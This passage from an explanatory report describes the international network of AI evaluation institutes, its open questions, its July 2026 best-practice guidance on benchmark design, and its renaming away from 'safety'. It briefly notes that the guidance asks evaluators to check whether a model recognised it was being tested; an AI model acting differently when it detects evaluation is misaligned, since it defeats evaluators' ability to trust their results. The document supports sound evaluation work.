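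The members left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. A tester with a risk model for the medicines chatbot would have to write down who could get hurt and how. Governments would probably find it harder to agree on that than on error bars. The members also left open what evaluators should do first when money is short, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of the models inside them.

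The guidance that followed in July 2026, *Best Practice*, gives more detail on procedure. NAAIMES tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results only from another, so that they don't tune a test until it gives the answer they want. It also tells them to record whether a model's safeguards were on and to look for signs that the model recognised the test. Evaluators should also justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications and state which aspects of the concept it is meant to measure are left out.

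These rules make disputes about harm easier to see. If an American evaluator had to state that a test of "safety" excluded misinformation, a Japanese reader would know what the score omitted. But the guidance is mostly about capability, and its example of a construct is the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. It doesn't cover tests of refusals or of how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret results. It would help someone measure how well the medicines chatbot answers pharmacology questions, but it doesn't cover most of what TAF-MED measures.

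The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports answers that individual members have since given to three of the open questions, but none to the question about risk models. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. France's advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision that their results will inform. Singapore's argues in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) for testing whole systems because those are what people use.

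### Dropping "safety" from the name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024, and its *Mission statement* (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". At the launch, the Network also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

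The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to new priorities and the speed of AI development. Britain, which became the Network's coordinator, presents better measurement as a way to build public trust and so increase AI adoption by people and businesses. The American explanation is more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI's aims in the Network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Nine other governments might accept the same rules for error bars without sharing those aims.

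Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, note that the network's change followed the renaming of the British and American institutes. A sceptic could conclude that governments have lost interest in harm and now want tests mainly to help sell AI. A defender could answer that "measurement" describes what the members can agree on, and that a narrower name may keep the United States in the network.

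The Network's work since then partly supports the sceptic. The second and third joint exercises tested for fraud, crime and breaches of privacy, whereas the July guidance is mostly about capability. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after those three. But the move away from testing for harm is far from complete. Singapore and South Korea published their test of data leaks half a year after the renaming, and in October 2026 about 30 people from the Japanese and South Korean institutes met to discuss testing across languages and cultures, though they announced no joint project. The Network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, and its members will then have to agree on whether sending a patient's name to a doctor is a leak, or let each evaluator decide.
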